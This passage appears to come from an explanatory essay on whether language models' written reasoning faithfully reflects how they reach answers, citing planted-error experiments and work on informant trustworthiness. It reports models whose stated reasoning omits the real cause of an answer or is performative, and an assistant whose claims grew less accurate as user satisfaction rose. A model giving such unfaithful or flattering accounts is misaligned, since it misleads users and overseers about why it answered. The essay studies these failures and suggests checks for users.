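*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out three requirements for faithful reasoning. The reasoning must at least partly settle the answer, it must include everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and changing it must change the answer. Suppose the woman mentions that a friend told her the deadline was 14 days, and the model then writes a tidy legal argument for 14 days that doesn't mention the friend. If the model gave that answer because of the friend's remark, the reasoning fails the second requirement, and reading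 it won't reveal the problem.

Jia and Mu (2026) tested the third requirement in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took a model's correct step-by-step answers, put an error in one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The table shows the results for Google's Gemma 2 9B.

| Type of question | Normal accuracy | Wrong answers after a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 86.5% | 3.9% |
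| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The kind of error might have explained the difference, since the planted errors were wrong numbers or operations in the arithmetic and false statements in the other two sets. Jia and Mu therefore also swapped the two kinds, and the difficulty of the question mattered far more than the kind of error. False statements led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of the school arithmetic problems, while numerical errors did so in 64.5% of hard multi-step arithmetic problems.

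They conclude that written reasoning has little effect on the answers to easy questions and much more on the answers to hard ones. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises other research with similar findings. Reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer, but it can also be "performative", meaning that the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

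But "decorative" may be too strong. A careful pupil who noticed a 7 in her working where the problem had a 2 would carry on with the 2, and we wouldn't conclude that the working was for show. The model still had the question and the earlier steps, and may have used them. The experiment measures how easily one false step misleads a model, which shows only part of what its reasoning does. The models were also small, with seven to nine billion parameters, and one that had learned from a model trained to reason was less easily misled. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an earlier comparison in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than others, although that comparison used only one kind of misleading hint.

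If Jia and Mu are right, the reasoning affects the answer most on hard questions, where a user is least able to spot a false step. She can still test whether the reasoning is faithful, using a method described in *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent. The method is to change the factor given as decisive and check whether the answer changes as it should. If a model's stated reason for recommending a settlement is the value of the house, the woman can halve that value and ask again in a new conversation. If the recommendation stays the same, the value of the house probably wasn't the real reason.

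### Telling good answers from fluent ones

*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) draws on Edward Craig's account of a good informant, who must be right most of the time and also have some detectable sign that people can use to tell when to rely on her. The chatbots that Full Fact tested gave right and wrong answers with the same confidence, so people couldn't use their tone to tell which answers to rely on.

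A model can explain something clearly without the experience that usually lies behind a person's clear explanation. Someone who can explain court deadlines clearly has usually dealt with them, so fluency is a fairly good reason to trust a person, and it is tempting to trust a model for the same reason. Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* makes a similar point about doctors. We assume that a doctor has examined real bodies, and we would be alarmed to discover that she never had. Chacón Sartori borrows a distinction from the philosopher Peter Lipton between explanations that are "lovely", meaning elegant and simple, and those that are likely to be true. Models learn to write text that people find compelling, which favours lovely explanations.

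Iizuka calculates how much a user's own judgement could help. Suppose 60% of a model's statements are true, and a user recognises 90% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones. Out of 100 statements, she accepts 54 true ones and 4 false ones, so 93% of the statements she accepts are true. A source that is often wrong can therefore still be quite useful to a reader who is good at spotting its errors.

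The result depends a lot on how well she spots falsehoods. If fluent writing leads her to accept half of the false statements, she believes 20 of them, and only 73% of her beliefs are true. If she accepts 90% of all the statements, true or false, only 60% of her beliefs are true, and her judgement has added nothing. Iizuka worries about this because people tend to respond to programs as if they were human, as ELIZA's users did. We may look for the hesitation an unsure person would show, but a model can produce false statements without it.

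There is less direct evidence about how often this happens. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that in ordinary conversation people treat chatbots as informants by default, arguing with them, getting frustrated by evasive answers, and citing them in discussions. But it concedes that this evidence rests partly on readers examining their own habits, and that researchers and other sophisticated users may treat the output as data to verify. *Machine Bullshit* shows how badly satisfaction can mislead. In its imaginary online shop, satisfaction ratings rose while the assistant's claims became less accurate.

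If false answers read as well as true ones, reading more carefully won't help much. Users have to check something more closely tied to truth than style is, such as whether the link opens to a page that supports the claim, or whether the code runs. The woman with 28 days to reply can look for the deadline printed on the document.
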